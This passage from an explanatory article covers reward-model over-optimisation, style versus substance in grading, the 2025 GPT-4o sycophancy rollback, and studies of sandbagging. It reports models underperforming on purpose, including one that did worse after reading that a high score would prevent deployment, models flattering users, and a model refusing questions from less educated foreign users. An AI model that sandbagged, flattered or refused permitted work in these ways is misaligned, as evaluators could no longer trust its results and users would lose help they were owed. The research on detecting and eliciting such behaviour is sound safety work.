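Laddering was bound to solve at least as many tasks as the single attempt, because it keeps every success from the first attempt and tries the remaining tasks again at high effort. Sun and colleagues therefore also used the DeepSWE results to compare it with two attempts at the same setting. Each cell shows the percentage of tasks solved and the average cost per task.

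| Model | Two attempts at lowest | Laddering | Two attempts at highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 2.8 ($0.03) | 57.1 ($0.31) | 70.6 ($0.43) |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 34.7 ($0.61) | 64.6 ($1.69) | 72.0 ($2.38) |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59.6 ($1.69) | 76.8 ($3.80) | 79.9 ($6.04) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.8 ($3.81) | 59.0 ($10.99) | 64.2 ($17.61) |
| GLM-5.2 | 52.7 ($4.78) | 57.5 ($5.50) | 61.5 ($6.14) |

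Two attempts at the highest setting solved the most tasks for all five models. This is good evidence that high effort helps on long programming tasks, even though lower effort did better on some individual ones. Laddering solves fewer tasks but costs less. For GPT-5.6-sol, it lowered the success rate by about three percentage points and the cost by 37 percent.

Without a reliable check, it is hard to predict which tasks need high effort. When Sun and colleagues had models choose their own setting from the task description, the results were not consistently better than with random settings. Testing the settings on a sample of similar tasks is a better guide. OpenAI recommends "xhigh" only where a developer's own tests show a clear benefit. Anthropic says that most of Claude Fable 5.2's gain in capability comes by "high", and that "max" often adds only a little to "xhigh".

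A short deadline can remove most of the benefit of reasoning. In a second experiment, Barazandeh and colleagues gave Haiku a fixed time to answer and automatically rejected the sample if the answer was late. With 60 seconds, low-effort reasoning earned 0.123 points more per decision than answering directly. With 2.1 seconds, the advantage fell to 0.005, because nearly half of the reasoned answers arrived too late. When the researchers applied the same short deadline to recorded answers, the late ones were worth about five times as much on average as those that arrived in time, so the deadline mostly removed the answers for which reasoning had been valuable.

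Maximum effort makes the most sense for a hard task where mistakes have serious consequences, the result is difficult to check and there is plenty of time, provided that tests on similar tasks have shown a gain over the next setting down. It also makes sense for measuring the best a model can do, which is one of the few uses for which Anthropic recommends "max" on Fable 5.2. Even then, one run at that setting can fall short of what the model would achieve in several.

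## When does a request for quality bring only the signs of quality?

A request for quality brings mostly the signs of quality when a model's answers vary more in style than in substance and the score behind the request rewards both. Substance usually still improves a little, but it can stop improving or get worse when style and substance compete, or when the request pushes the score to levels where nobody has checked it.

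### How a high score divides

Suppose a grader's score is the sum of substance (whether the answer is right and useful) and style (whether it looks like good work). Across the answers a model might give, the two are independent and normally distributed, with variances of 0.2 and 0.8, so the score has a variance of 1. Let X be an answer's substance and S its score, both measured from their averages. To find out how much substance a given score implies, look for the number c that makes X − cS uncorrelated with S:

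covariance of X − cS with S = 0.2 − c × 1 = 0, so c = 0.2

When everything is normally distributed, uncorrelated quantities are also independent. The remainder X − 0.2S therefore averages zero whatever the score is, and the average substance of answers that score S is 0.2 × S. Asking for a score 3 above average gives

substance: 0.2 × 3 = 0.6
style: 0.8 × 3 = 2.4

An answer with those values is better in substance than 91 percent of the model's ordinary answers and more polished than 99.6 percent of them. The improvement is real, but the polish is exaggerated relative to the substance. About 7 percent of the answers that score 3 have less substance than the average answer.

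How much of a high score comes from substance depends on how much the answers vary in style and substance, not on how much the grader cares about each. If the grader compares only answers of similar length and layout, the variance of style might drop to 0.2. In an equally rare score, three standard deviations above average, substance then accounts for half the gain and rises by 0.95 instead of 0.6.

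The split is also kinder if good substance and good style tend to occur together. The general formula is

average rise in substance = rise in score × (variance of substance + covariance) / variance of score

If substance and the signs of quality have a correlation of 0.5, a score 3 above average brings a gain of 0.86 in substance. At a correlation of −0.5 there is no gain, and at stronger negative correlations substance falls. A negative correlation could arise under a word limit, for example, where every sentence of reassurance replaces a sentence of argument.

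Rare tricks are a worse problem than ordinary style. Suppose style makes no difference except in one answer in a thousand, where a trick adds 3 points. Substance alone reaches 3 about once in 100 billion answers, so nearly every answer that scores 3 uses the trick and has only average substance. An agent that copies a leaked fix is using a trick like this. But if style could never add more than 1 point, any answer that scored 3 would have at least 2 points of substance, though the model might be unable to produce one.

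### Reward over-optimisation

Developers often train a reward model to predict which of two answers people will prefer, then select a language model's answers, or train the language model, to score well on it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how true quality changes as answers are optimized more strongly for that score. Because human ratings would have cost too much, the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They used its comparisons of 100,000 pairs of answers to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized answers for the proxy score and scored the results with the gold model.

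They applied the pressure in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers and a program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, the language model's weights change. For both, the researchers measured how far the answers had moved from the original model's by d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-n, this divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. Two curves fitted the gold score well:

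best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)
reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. The gold score peaks where its slope is zero, at d = α / (2β) for best-of-n and at d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. After that, the proxy score keeps rising while the gold score falls. With invented constants of α = 0.6 and β = 0.15, keeping the best of 10 answers raises the gold score by 0.50, the best of 148 raises it by 0.60, and the best of 60,000 raises it by only 0.40. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted their results up to n = 60,000.

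The split between substance and style can't explain the fall in the gold score. Gao and colleagues derive the same division by variance and note that, if this were the only effect, the gold score would always rise with the proxy score, but more slowly. They attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike any the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy will keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping. They had seen optimised models write very long answers when short ones would have been better.

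Quality peaked higher with larger proxies and more comparisons. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were hardly better than chance. A larger language model gained less from the process, since it started out better, but its quality peaked at nearly the same distance.

We don't know how much optimization pressure a sentence in a prompt applies, so these curves don't predict what "write the best answer you can" will do. They are more relevant to numerical targets. Gao and colleagues suggest testing that link by asking a decision transformer for a series of proxy scores and recording the true score it achieves at each one.

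### How far more data can raise the peak

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in methods that train a language model directly on people's choices between answers, without a separate reward model. The reinforcement learning curve also fit these methods' results, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score. Correcting for length during training didn't fix the problem and may have made it worse.

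Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the best achievable gain depends on the number of comparisons, M. In their simplified model, the true quality of answers is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and a share p of all possible answers is relevant to any one prompt. No method can then gain more than

σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

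where K is the allowed KL divergence. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and give no information about the rest, so the most one can do is pick the best of the relevant ones among those 2M. The best of N normally distributed values is only about √(2 log N) standard deviations above average, which grows extremely slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by just 40 percent.

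The researchers then repeated the gold-and-proxy experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters. As they increased M from 600 to 300,000, the peak gold score followed √(log M), which explained 99.2 percent of the variation for their smallest proxy. A plain logarithm explained 99.0 percent, so the data barely distinguish the two, but both fit far better than a straight line, which explained 57 percent. The practical advice is to let K grow roughly with log(pM). A developer who pushes further is asking for a score that the comparisons can't support, like someone who sets a target return above the return of every recorded episode.

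### The answers that reward models rate highest

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, examined which answers reward models score highest. They had ten open reward models score every token in their vocabularies, up to about 256,000 per model, as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

One model scored "LOVE" in capitals highest, ahead of "love". It put "miraculous" just above "miracle", although the question asks for a thing. It also scored "hope" below "sonder", a word coined in 2012 for the realisation that strangers have lives as vivid as one's own. A second model from the same developer put "freedom" first.

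For longer answers, the researchers used a program that repeatedly swaps tokens to raise the score. Many of the winning strings were ungrammatical. One of the highest-scoring answers the program found to "What is the worst thing ever?" contained the words "PHD HERE" and ended "This famous response WINS!", but didn't mention anything bad.

A language model would almost never write that string, and conditioning can only make text that a model already writes more common. The example therefore shows a risk of heavy optimisation rather than the likely result of a polite request. The disagreement among the ten models matters more in practice. When they ranked about 7,500 people, things and concepts, five put "Unconditional love" first, one put "Sports bra" first and another put the book "Gödel, Escher, Bach" first. If reward models trained for similar purposes agree only moderately about what is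 best, their highest scores must partly reflect their quirks.

### Asking more strongly than the data justify

Image generators have a dial for exaggerating a request. A diffusion model makes a picture by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at each step. During training, developers sometimes hide the label, such as "tiger", so the model learns to estimate the noise both with the label and without it. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022) introduced a way of combining the two estimates:

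guided estimate = estimate without label + s × (estimate with label − estimate without label)

With s = 1, this is the ordinary estimate for a tiger. With s = 3, the model moves three times as far in the direction that distinguishes pictures of tigers from pictures in general. Karvonen's skill vector for chess amplified a difference in much the same way.

Using guidance to exaggerate a condition slightly can greatly improve a model's output, possibly because a trained model's conditional estimates are too vague to begin with. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) gives the example of an image model whose FID, a measure of how far generated pictures differ from real ones, fell from 9.62 without guidance to 2.27 with guidance at s = 1.5.

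Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues (2024), in *What does guidance do?*, studied what happens at stronger settings. People had assumed that guidance draws pictures x from the distribution

P(x) × P(label | x)^s, rescaled to add up to 1

which favours pictures that clearly fit the label. The researchers prove that it doesn't. In their simplest case, there are two classes that don't overlap at all. Every point in the positive class then has a probability of exactly 1 of belonging to it, and 1 raised to any power is still 1, so increasing s should make no difference. In fact, stronger guidance pushes the samples toward the edge of the class that is farthest from the other class. The assumed formula goes wrong because sharpening a distribution and then adding noise gives a different result from adding noise and then sharpening.

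The samples become less varied and turn into what the researchers call "archetypes". A tiger at the far edge of its class is as different as possible from everything that isn't a tiger, but it isn't necessarily a typical tiger or a good picture of one. If the model's estimates contain any error, strong enough guidance can also push samples outside the class, because they pass through regions where the model has seen little data.

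Chidambaram and colleagues checked this with real images, judging quality by eye. For handwritten digits, s = 4 looked best among the settings they tried. For photographs, s = 5 looked best. It was the highest setting at which the model didn't produce impossible colour values, and stronger guidance introduced visual oddities. Their proofs cover only two classes on a line. *Angle Domain Guidance* (2025) extends the analysis to many classes in many dimensions and finds that guidance pushes only "surface classes" to the edge, a group that includes both classes when there are just two on a line.

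An instruction such as "you are a world-class expert" might have a similar effect on text if a model responds by emphasizing whatever separates expert writing from ordinary writing, including jargon. This is only an analogy, because a prompt doesn't apply the guidance formula and none of these experiments involved text.

### Measuring caricature in text

Social scientists had begun asking language models to answer surveys as, say, an 80-year-old or a conservative. *CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) introduced a way to measure caricature in such simulations. When GPT-4 played a nonbinary person commenting on computers in a forum, it wrote mainly about identity, but when it played an unspecified "person", it wrote about computers.

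A caricature, on their definition, both identifies its subject and exaggerates what sets the subject apart. They measure this in three steps:

1. The model writes about the topic without a persona, and as the persona without a topic.
2. A classifier tries to tell answers with the persona from answers without it. If it can't, there is no caricature.
3. A program finds the words that separate the two sets of texts from step 1, and uses them to define an axis running from the topic to the persona. It then scores how close each answer lies to the persona's end.

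The final score is roughly 0 for an answer anyone might give on the topic, and 1 for an answer that resembles the persona talking about no particular topic.

With 100 outputs for each combination, the classifier distinguished every persona from the default better than chance. In the forum setting, the nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle-Eastern and conservative personas were the most exaggerated. General topics such as health produced more exaggeration than specific questions did, and exaggeration declined as the researchers made the health topics more specific.

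The measure could be applied to expert personas with little change. Comparing a cardiologist persona's answer about a particular patient with what the same persona writes when given no topic would show how much of the answer is generic doctor talk. If the finding about topics carries over, a detailed task should leave less room for caricature than a vague one. But the measure detects only caricature. Cheng and colleagues found that simulated women's comments scored low despite containing many stereotypes, and a wrong answer in plain language would also score low.

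### Length, confidence and flattery in 2026

Recent studies of reward models look for particular signs of quality. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) counts characters, paragraph breaks, bold text and exclamation marks (as in "Sure!") because reward models can favour answers with more of them.

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, four of them close to the state of the art. When a correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure", the models' accuracy at choosing it over a wrong answer dropped by an average of 22.6 percent. When the user suggested a wrong answer to questions that each model had judged correctly without a suggestion, the models favoured the answer that agreed with the user in 24 to 63 percent of cases.

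The oldest of the five models favoured long solutions to school mathematics problems. Several newer ones, whose developers had selected training data to remove that bias, penalised length so much that they could rate a short wrong solution above a long correct one.

Removing one sign of quality can also strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model against a reward model and subtracted points for length. With the strongest penalty, average answer length fell from 204 to 170 tokens. But the model's expressed confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions it answers in its own words, fell from 56 to 41 percent. Neither changed when the researchers trained without the penalty. Multiple-choice accuracy stayed the same throughout, so the model probably hadn't lost the knowledge. Expressions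 of doubt make answers longer, so a length penalty favors dropping them. Shorter answers also leave less room for reasoning, which may account for some of the lost accuracy.

Flattery and length are connected in finished chat models too. Lamparth and colleagues collected 14,375 replies from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong in a personal dispute. Replies that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for the model and the prompt. Telling someone they behaved badly apparently takes more words. A user or developer who rewards brevity may therefore unintentionally get more agreement.

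### Training for approval

The best-known failure of this kind in a commercial product came from training rather than a prompt. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes a model that aimed to please users by flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse.

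Among other changes, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are informative, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to approve of replies that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. In an earlier statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and that replies had become "overly supportive but disingenuous".

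The update's scores on OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and decided to go ahead because the users had responded well. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

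The trial with users was unlikely to catch the problem because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up ratings that the training had rewarded. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and since it made several changes at once, nobody outside the company can tell how much the ratings contributed. Still, the episode is consistent with the relationship between substance and style. Giving more weight to a signal that mixes usefulness with pleasantness raises both, but pleasantness is much easier for a model to increase.

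### Is style part of quality?

One objection is that people want good style. Headings help a reader find the answer, a worked solution is longer than a bare number for good reason, and much of the value of a speech or a condolence letter is in its style. If a unit of style is worth half as much to the reader as a unit of substance, the answer that scored 3 in the first example is worth 1.8 more than average (0.6 + 0.5 × 2.4), three times the 0.6 from substance alone.

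This is right, within limits. Some developers of newer reward models ignored it and treated length purely as a nuisance, and their models could then give correct solutions lower scores for being thorough. PRISM uses a persona's style only on tasks where it seems to help, which is more sensible than suppressing style everywhere.

But style helps only up to a point, and a score may not reflect that. The first few headings help more than the next twenty, and people don't always choose the more elaborate answer. *BiasReducer* (2026) builds a test from real comparisons in which people preferred the shorter answer, and the other was at least 1.3 times as long with at least as much formatting. A reward model that has learned only to prefer longer, neater answers will get every one of these comparisons wrong.

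A fair test of whether style helps readers would keep a response's content fixed, vary its presentation, and measure what readers can do with each version, such as how quickly they find the answer or how often they notice a mistake. Asking which version they like would measure their approval, which can rise even when the style doesn't help them.

Confidence is the clearest example of a style that helps only in the right amount. A confident tone is useful to a reader if the model sounds sure when it is right and doubtful when it is wrong. In the experiment with the length penalty, Lamparth and colleagues measured how well the model's stated confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. As the model became more confident and its answers sounded more expert, the figure fell from 0.72 to 0.65, so its tone became a less reliable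 guide to which answers to believe.

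## If a model is giving less than it can, does asking for its best recover the rest?

Asking an underperforming model for its best usually recovers only part of the missing performance, and sometimes none. The result depends largely on why the model is underperforming. If it is imitating poor work in its prompt, a plain request helps a little. If developers have trained it to hide an ability, prompts don't reliably bring the ability back, but training on a single good example often restores it in full. A model may also do badly after reading that a good score would count against it, and in one case this happened even though the instructions had asked for maximum performance.

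Underperformance here means any result below what the model can do. Sandbagging is underperformance that is deliberate or trained in.

### Bugs that lead to more bugs

Codex was an early OpenAI model for writing code. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) describes a test in which Codex received 158 short programming problems, often preceded by three solved examples. In some prompts the example solutions were correct, and in others they contained subtle bugs, such as a single wrong character or a loop that ran one step too far. Codex wrote worse programs after the buggy examples, although its results with the correct ones showed that it could do better.

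Some prompts also included a comment just before the new problem, telling the model to write correct code even if the previous code contained bugs. The comment helped a little but didn't close the gap.

*Inverse Scaling* (2023) points out that larger versions of Codex still wrote more correct programs than smaller ones after buggy examples, but the gap between their results after good and buggy examples was also wider. In the training data, buggy code tends to be followed by further buggy code, so a model that predicts code better is also better at imitating bad programmers.

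The comment may have done so little because it was weaker evidence about the code's author than the buggy solutions were. Suppose, with invented numbers, that careful and careless authors are equally common and that a careless author is four times as likely to write a buggy solution. After three buggy solutions, the odds are 64 to 1 that the author is careless. If the comment is four times as common in careful authors' files, it lowers those odds only to 16 to 1, so the probability that the author is careful rises from 1.5 percent to 6 percent. Codex also lacked the post-training that gives instructions more influence in chat assistants.

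The buggy examples might instead have confused Codex because they were unlike its training data. The researchers thought this unlikely, since public code is full of such bugs. They suggested labelling the training code by quality and then asking for the top label. (Korbak and colleagues later tried a marker for tidy code, which made Python tidier but not more correct.)

Later studies found that bugs in the prompt still cause failures, though not always through imitation. *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) had models finish half-written programs. On one set of problems, a potential bug in the first half cut the success rate from 41–55 percent, depending on the model, to 0.5–3 percent. The models did better, at 4–9 percent, when they started from scratch. To finish the buggy programs, they had to work around the bug, but they often carried on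 as if it weren't there, or changed course and still failed. This looks more like poor repair skills than imitation of a careless author.

*Model See, Model Do* (2026) reports that code models wrote known bugs more often than the corresponding fixes, even though their training data contained more of the fixes. Yet the fixed version scored higher in the same models by one measure, the probability of the least likely token. The models seem to have had information about which version was better but not used it when writing. Similarly, Maia-2's internal state still contained information about threats on the board when the model was playing at a low rating.

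### Worse answers for some users

A prompt can also contain clues about the person asking. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put a short description of the user before each multiple-choice question. One experiment used pairs of descriptions that differed in the user's education but had the same hobbies and nearly the same wording. Each cell below gives the percentage of correct answers on school science questions, then on TruthfulQA, the set of questions with popular wrong answers.

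| Description of the user | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2 / 81.0 | 95.6 / 78.2 | 88.7 / 44.1 |
| American, more educated | 95.4 / 79.9 | 94.1 / 76.5 | 67.4 / 48.5 |
| American, less educated | 96.2 / 79.1 | 91.7 / 74.1 | 74.3 / 45.7 |
| Iranian, more educated | 96.0 / 80.4 | 94.8 / 77.4 | 77.0 / 48.4 |
| Iranian, less educated | 95.4 / 80.2 | 69.3 / 66.2 | 66.0 / 50.1 |

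Claude's score on the science questions dropped by 26 percentage points for the less educated Iranian user, but by only 4 for the less educated American. GPT-4's scores hardly changed, although its science score fell by two to three points for less educated users with another set of descriptions. Llama did worse on science with each of the four descriptions than with none, and worse for the educated American than for the less educated one, so education alone doesn't explain its drop. Its science score was slightly higher with six other descriptions, based on real doctoral students, than with none.

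Some of Claude's replies look like imitation, written in a mock dialect or as if Claude were the user. When asked about beating inflation, it wrote, "In my village, we do not worry about such complicated money matters". The model had apparently taken the description as the start of a story and continued it in character.

Imitation is only part of the explanation. Across the experiments, Claude declined to answer 10.9 percent of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6 percent when it had no description of the user, and each refusal counted against its accuracy. For example, it declined to answer a question about nuclear bombs from a less educated Russian user, but answered the same question when it knew nothing about the person. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suspect that human raters contributed during training by rewarding answers that matched their own mistaken beliefs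 or discouraging answers that might mislead someone.

They didn't test whether asking for the best answer would remove the difference. A request might get a model to drop the villager's voice, but seems less likely to overcome a refusal. Presenting yourself as an expert isn't a reliable fix either. Across the six descriptions of doctoral students, Claude's TruthfulQA score ranged from 72.3 percent for an Iranian woman to 82.2 percent for a Chinese man. The descriptions of less educated users were caricatures, which may have exaggerated the effect, and the models are now more than two years old.

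Ordinary differences in language also affect accuracy. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) found that models, most of them small, gave fewer correct answers to questions in dialects such as Singaporean and African American English. On MMLU exam questions that a model had answered correctly in standard English, accuracy fell by 7 to 20 points in those two dialects. Counting only those questions exaggerates the drop, because some of the original answers were lucky guesses that any rewording could undo, but accuracy also fell on the full sets of questions. The models also predicted the dialect text less accurately, so the drop may reflect poorer understanding of the questions rather than a judgement about who was asking.

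### Abilities behind a password

Training can also teach a model to underperform. Developers may do this by accident, since some methods for removing dangerous knowledge only hide it. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) tested ways of recovering hidden abilities. They built models that perform well when the prompt contains a password and otherwise imitate a much weaker model. This lets researchers measure how much ability is hidden, then try to recover it without the password.

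For coding and mathematics problems, further training on a single good solution was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. One solution can't teach a model to program, so the training must have uncovered an ability the model already had. Recovering performance on the MMLU exam questions took a few hundred examples, probably because each example was only the letter of the right answer, which carries little information and is easy to memorise.

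The quality of the examples mattered more than the number. With solutions from Llama 7B, a weak model that was often wrong, the locked models became better than Llama 7B but stayed worse than they were with the password, however many solutions the researchers used. Good examples from one subject also unlocked the models' abilities in other subjects, in some cases even when each subject had its own password.

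Evaluators who lack good examples can still use reinforcement learning if they can recognise a right answer. This recovered most of the locked model's coding ability. It worked much less well in mathematics, because the locked model was imitating a model so bad at the subject that there were few right answers to reinforce.

Greenblatt and colleagues did not try to protect their models against clever prompts, so their work provides little evidence about what a request can do. In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter and colleagues tested models with hidden abilities, comparing prompting, fine-tuning and steering, which adds a fixed push to a model's internal activity, as Karvonen's skill vector did in chess. According to Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, prompting and fine-tuning both brought out hidden abilities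 on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning worked for writing code. Steering failed on both kinds of task. The prompts included solved examples, so they gave the models more help than a request to try hard would.

### A switch inside the model

Le and colleagues found that steering fails because it pushes the model's internal state by a fixed amount instead of moving it to the right place. Their alternative, reference-grafting, takes three steps:

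1. Record the model's internal activity on the same questions while it answers normally and while it holds back. Two to five pairs of recordings are enough.
2. Subtract the average of one group from the average of the other to find the direction, v, that separates the two states.
3. While the model answers new questions, move its activity along v to the position, t, that it has when the model answers normally.

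If h is the model's activity at some layer and v has length 1, the change is

new h = h − (h · v) × v + t × v

The middle term removes the activity's current position along v, and the last term adds the normal one. A program chooses a few layers at which to do this. Across eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, grafting recovered 94 to 101 percent of the accuracy the password unlocks, about as much as fine-tuning did. Grafting was less consistent on models that Hofstätter and colleagues released, recovering 99 and 94 percent on two Mistral models but only 44 percent on a Gemma model.

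The researchers also moved one model's activity gradually from its locked position to its normal one. Accuracy stayed low at first, rose sharply about 60 percent of the way along, and then levelled off. The locked position was at −28 and the normal one at +68, so the sharp rise came at about +30. An edit that reset the position to zero stopped short of that point and recovered only 26 percent of the hidden accuracy.

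If prompts act on the same switch, a mild request could push the model in the right direction without changing its answers. Le and colleagues didn't test this, but it would explain how many reasonable requests can have no effect on a model that then answers perfectly when given its password.

Grafting requires recordings of the model answering normally, and an evaluator who can obtain those for a dangerous task already knows how to get the model to show the ability. However, a direction found with school science questions also unlocked hazardous knowledge, so recordings on harmless questions might be enough if the model holds back on those too. The direction depends on how the model came to hold back, and one found in a model that is following an instruction to fail doesn't unlock a password-locked model. Grafting also failed against circuit-breaking, a safety method that trains a model to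 divert its internal activity whenever a forbidden topic comes up. The model diverted the activity again after each edit.

Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, looked for signs that a model is holding back in its attention heads, the units that pass information between parts of a text. They had four models answer 400 exam questions, once when told to answer correctly and once when encouraged to answer wrongly. They drew a link between two heads if their activity tended to vary together, and used four methods to sort the heads into groups. With every model and method, the heads had fewer links within their groups when the model was underperforming. The differences were small, at 0.3 to 1.7 percentage points, but rewording the honest instructions never changed the result by more than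 0.24 points.

Switching off the heads that had lost the most links recovered more of the missing accuracy than switching off random heads. When the model was trying to answer correctly, switching them off lowered accuracy by at most 1.25 percentage points. The amount recovered varied between models. Deleting the prompt would have recovered all of it, so the more useful result is that a small set of heads contributes to the underperformance. The researchers also used these heads to improve existing methods for recovering hidden abilities.

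### An auditing game

In these experiments, the researchers knew which models were holding back. An evaluator wouldn't, so Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute and its partners, tested detection under more realistic conditions in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed unless they received a password, and a second team had to find those two. The second team could compare them with Llama 3.1 8B, a weak model it knew to be honest.

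The testers first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and examine the models' internal activity. They then had another 80 person-hours when they could also train the models. The last two columns show their estimates of the chance that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | What it really was | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
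| Oak | Sandbagging on hacking challenges only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest, but fond of double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest, but sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest, a disguised copy of the comparison model | 95% | 95% |

The testers got one model right in the first stage and two in the second, which is worse than they would have done by guessing. They even wrote in their first report that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". The rules required at least 90 percent confidence to catch a sandbagger, so they probably overstated their suspicions.

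Most of the testers' early mistakes came from prompting. They tried solved examples and sixteen other prompts, including Bible verses, and looked for surprising improvements. This gave them their one success, when a prompt raised Oak's score on the hacking challenges by 8 percentage points. But Cedar improved less than the comparison model, and honest models sometimes improved just as much after prompts that had nothing to do with the task. Even when a prompt raised a score, the testers had no principled way to tell whether the model had been sandbagging or the prompt just suited it.

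Transcripts weren't much better evidence. Cedar's mistakes looked like those of a genuinely weaker model, while an automated reader found Baobab's honest mistakes highly suspicious. The testers also distrusted Yew for repeating commands that had already failed, although Yew was their comparison model with extra layers that did nothing. A classifier trained to recognise deception from internal activity correctly gave Cedar high scores. But it also reacted to double negatives, which the first team had put into Baobab and Oak to trigger it, and the testers didn't trust it enough to rely on it.

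Training was far more effective. The testers repeatedly trained a suspect on a stronger model's correct solution to a single question. This always raised Cedar to at least the level it reached with its password. They ran out of time to train Yew or try the method on the hacking challenges. After the game, Taylor and colleagues trained Oak on one solved hacking challenge, which raised its score by about 35 percentage points. Two other kinds of training did less well. Training the models not to refuse had no effect on the sandbaggers. Training on different tasks helped with Cedar but wouldn't have exposed a model like Oak that sandbagged on only one task.

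Training on one solution also improved honest models, which caused false alarms. Baobab, an honest model, gained 10 points on difficult science questions, so the testers continued to suspect it. Most models became nearly perfect at noughts and crosses, because their opponent always played the same way and they could copy the winning moves from the example. These gains don't matter to an evaluator who only wants to know what a model can do, but they make it hard to tell how much a model was hiding. Oak's password raised its hacking score by only 13 points, so most of its 35-point improvement from training must have come from something other than removing the sandbagging.

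### When a good score has a price

All these models had been trained or told to underperform. A more worrying possibility is that a model does so on its own because it expects a good result to have bad consequences. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, tested this with the open model Mistral Large. Its instructions encouraged it to do as well as it could on a mathematics test, but one of the files it opened was a developer's note that the model would not be deployed if it did too well.

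Mistral Large underperformed even though nobody had told it to and it was still being asked for maximum performance. An earlier version of the test had also made Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and OpenAI's o1 underperform. The result doesn't establish that Mistral Large was protecting itself. Tice and colleagues made sure that it read the note before every question, and it may have taken the note as a hint that the developer wanted a low score. Either way, asking for its best didn't cancel the note's effect.

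The researchers recovered the missing performance by adding random noise to the model's weights. Noise normally makes a model worse, but it can disrupt the tendency to hold back before it damages the underlying ability. They measured its effect with

improvement ratio = best accuracy with noise / accuracy without noise

The ratio for Mistral Large was 1.52, compared with 1.08 when the note said that a *poor* score would prevent deployment. Each figure comes from a single test. A ratio slightly above 1 is normal even for honest models, because the researchers took the best result from hundreds of noisy versions.

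Much higher ratios can be misleading. When the researchers told the small model Phi-3-medium to answer science questions incorrectly, noise multiplied its accuracy by 10.3. Its accuracy must therefore have started below 10 percent, whereas guessing among four options would score 25 percent. If it started at 2.5 percent, noise could produce almost the same ratio just by making the model guess. The Mistral Large result doesn't have this problem, because its mathematics questions weren't multiple choice.

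Studies also disagree about whether adding noise recovers the lost performance of password-locked models. Tice and colleagues saw large improvements in two such models, but Le and colleagues found that noise failed on all eleven of theirs. At best, adding noise is an easy first check, and a model that doesn't improve could still be performing below its ability.

### What Anthropic found in its own models

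Developers now look for sandbagging before they release a model. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) describes a check of 2,440 transcripts from tests of hazardous biology, hacking and AI research. Another Claude model scored each transcript for signs of refusal, deliberate inaccuracy or low helpfulness, and a researcher read the nine that stood out.

In two of the nine cases, a version of the model that Anthropic had trained not to refuse harmful requests, so that tests would reveal its full ability, reasoned that it should not try too hard at part of a hazardous biology task. In six others, the same version considered refusing but decided to do the work. In the last, the model declined to use a trick that would have inflated its score. Anthropic saw no concerning sandbagging in the finished model. The company said the hesitation added some uncertainty to its biology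 results but probably had little effect, partly because the resulting work didn't seem any less useful.

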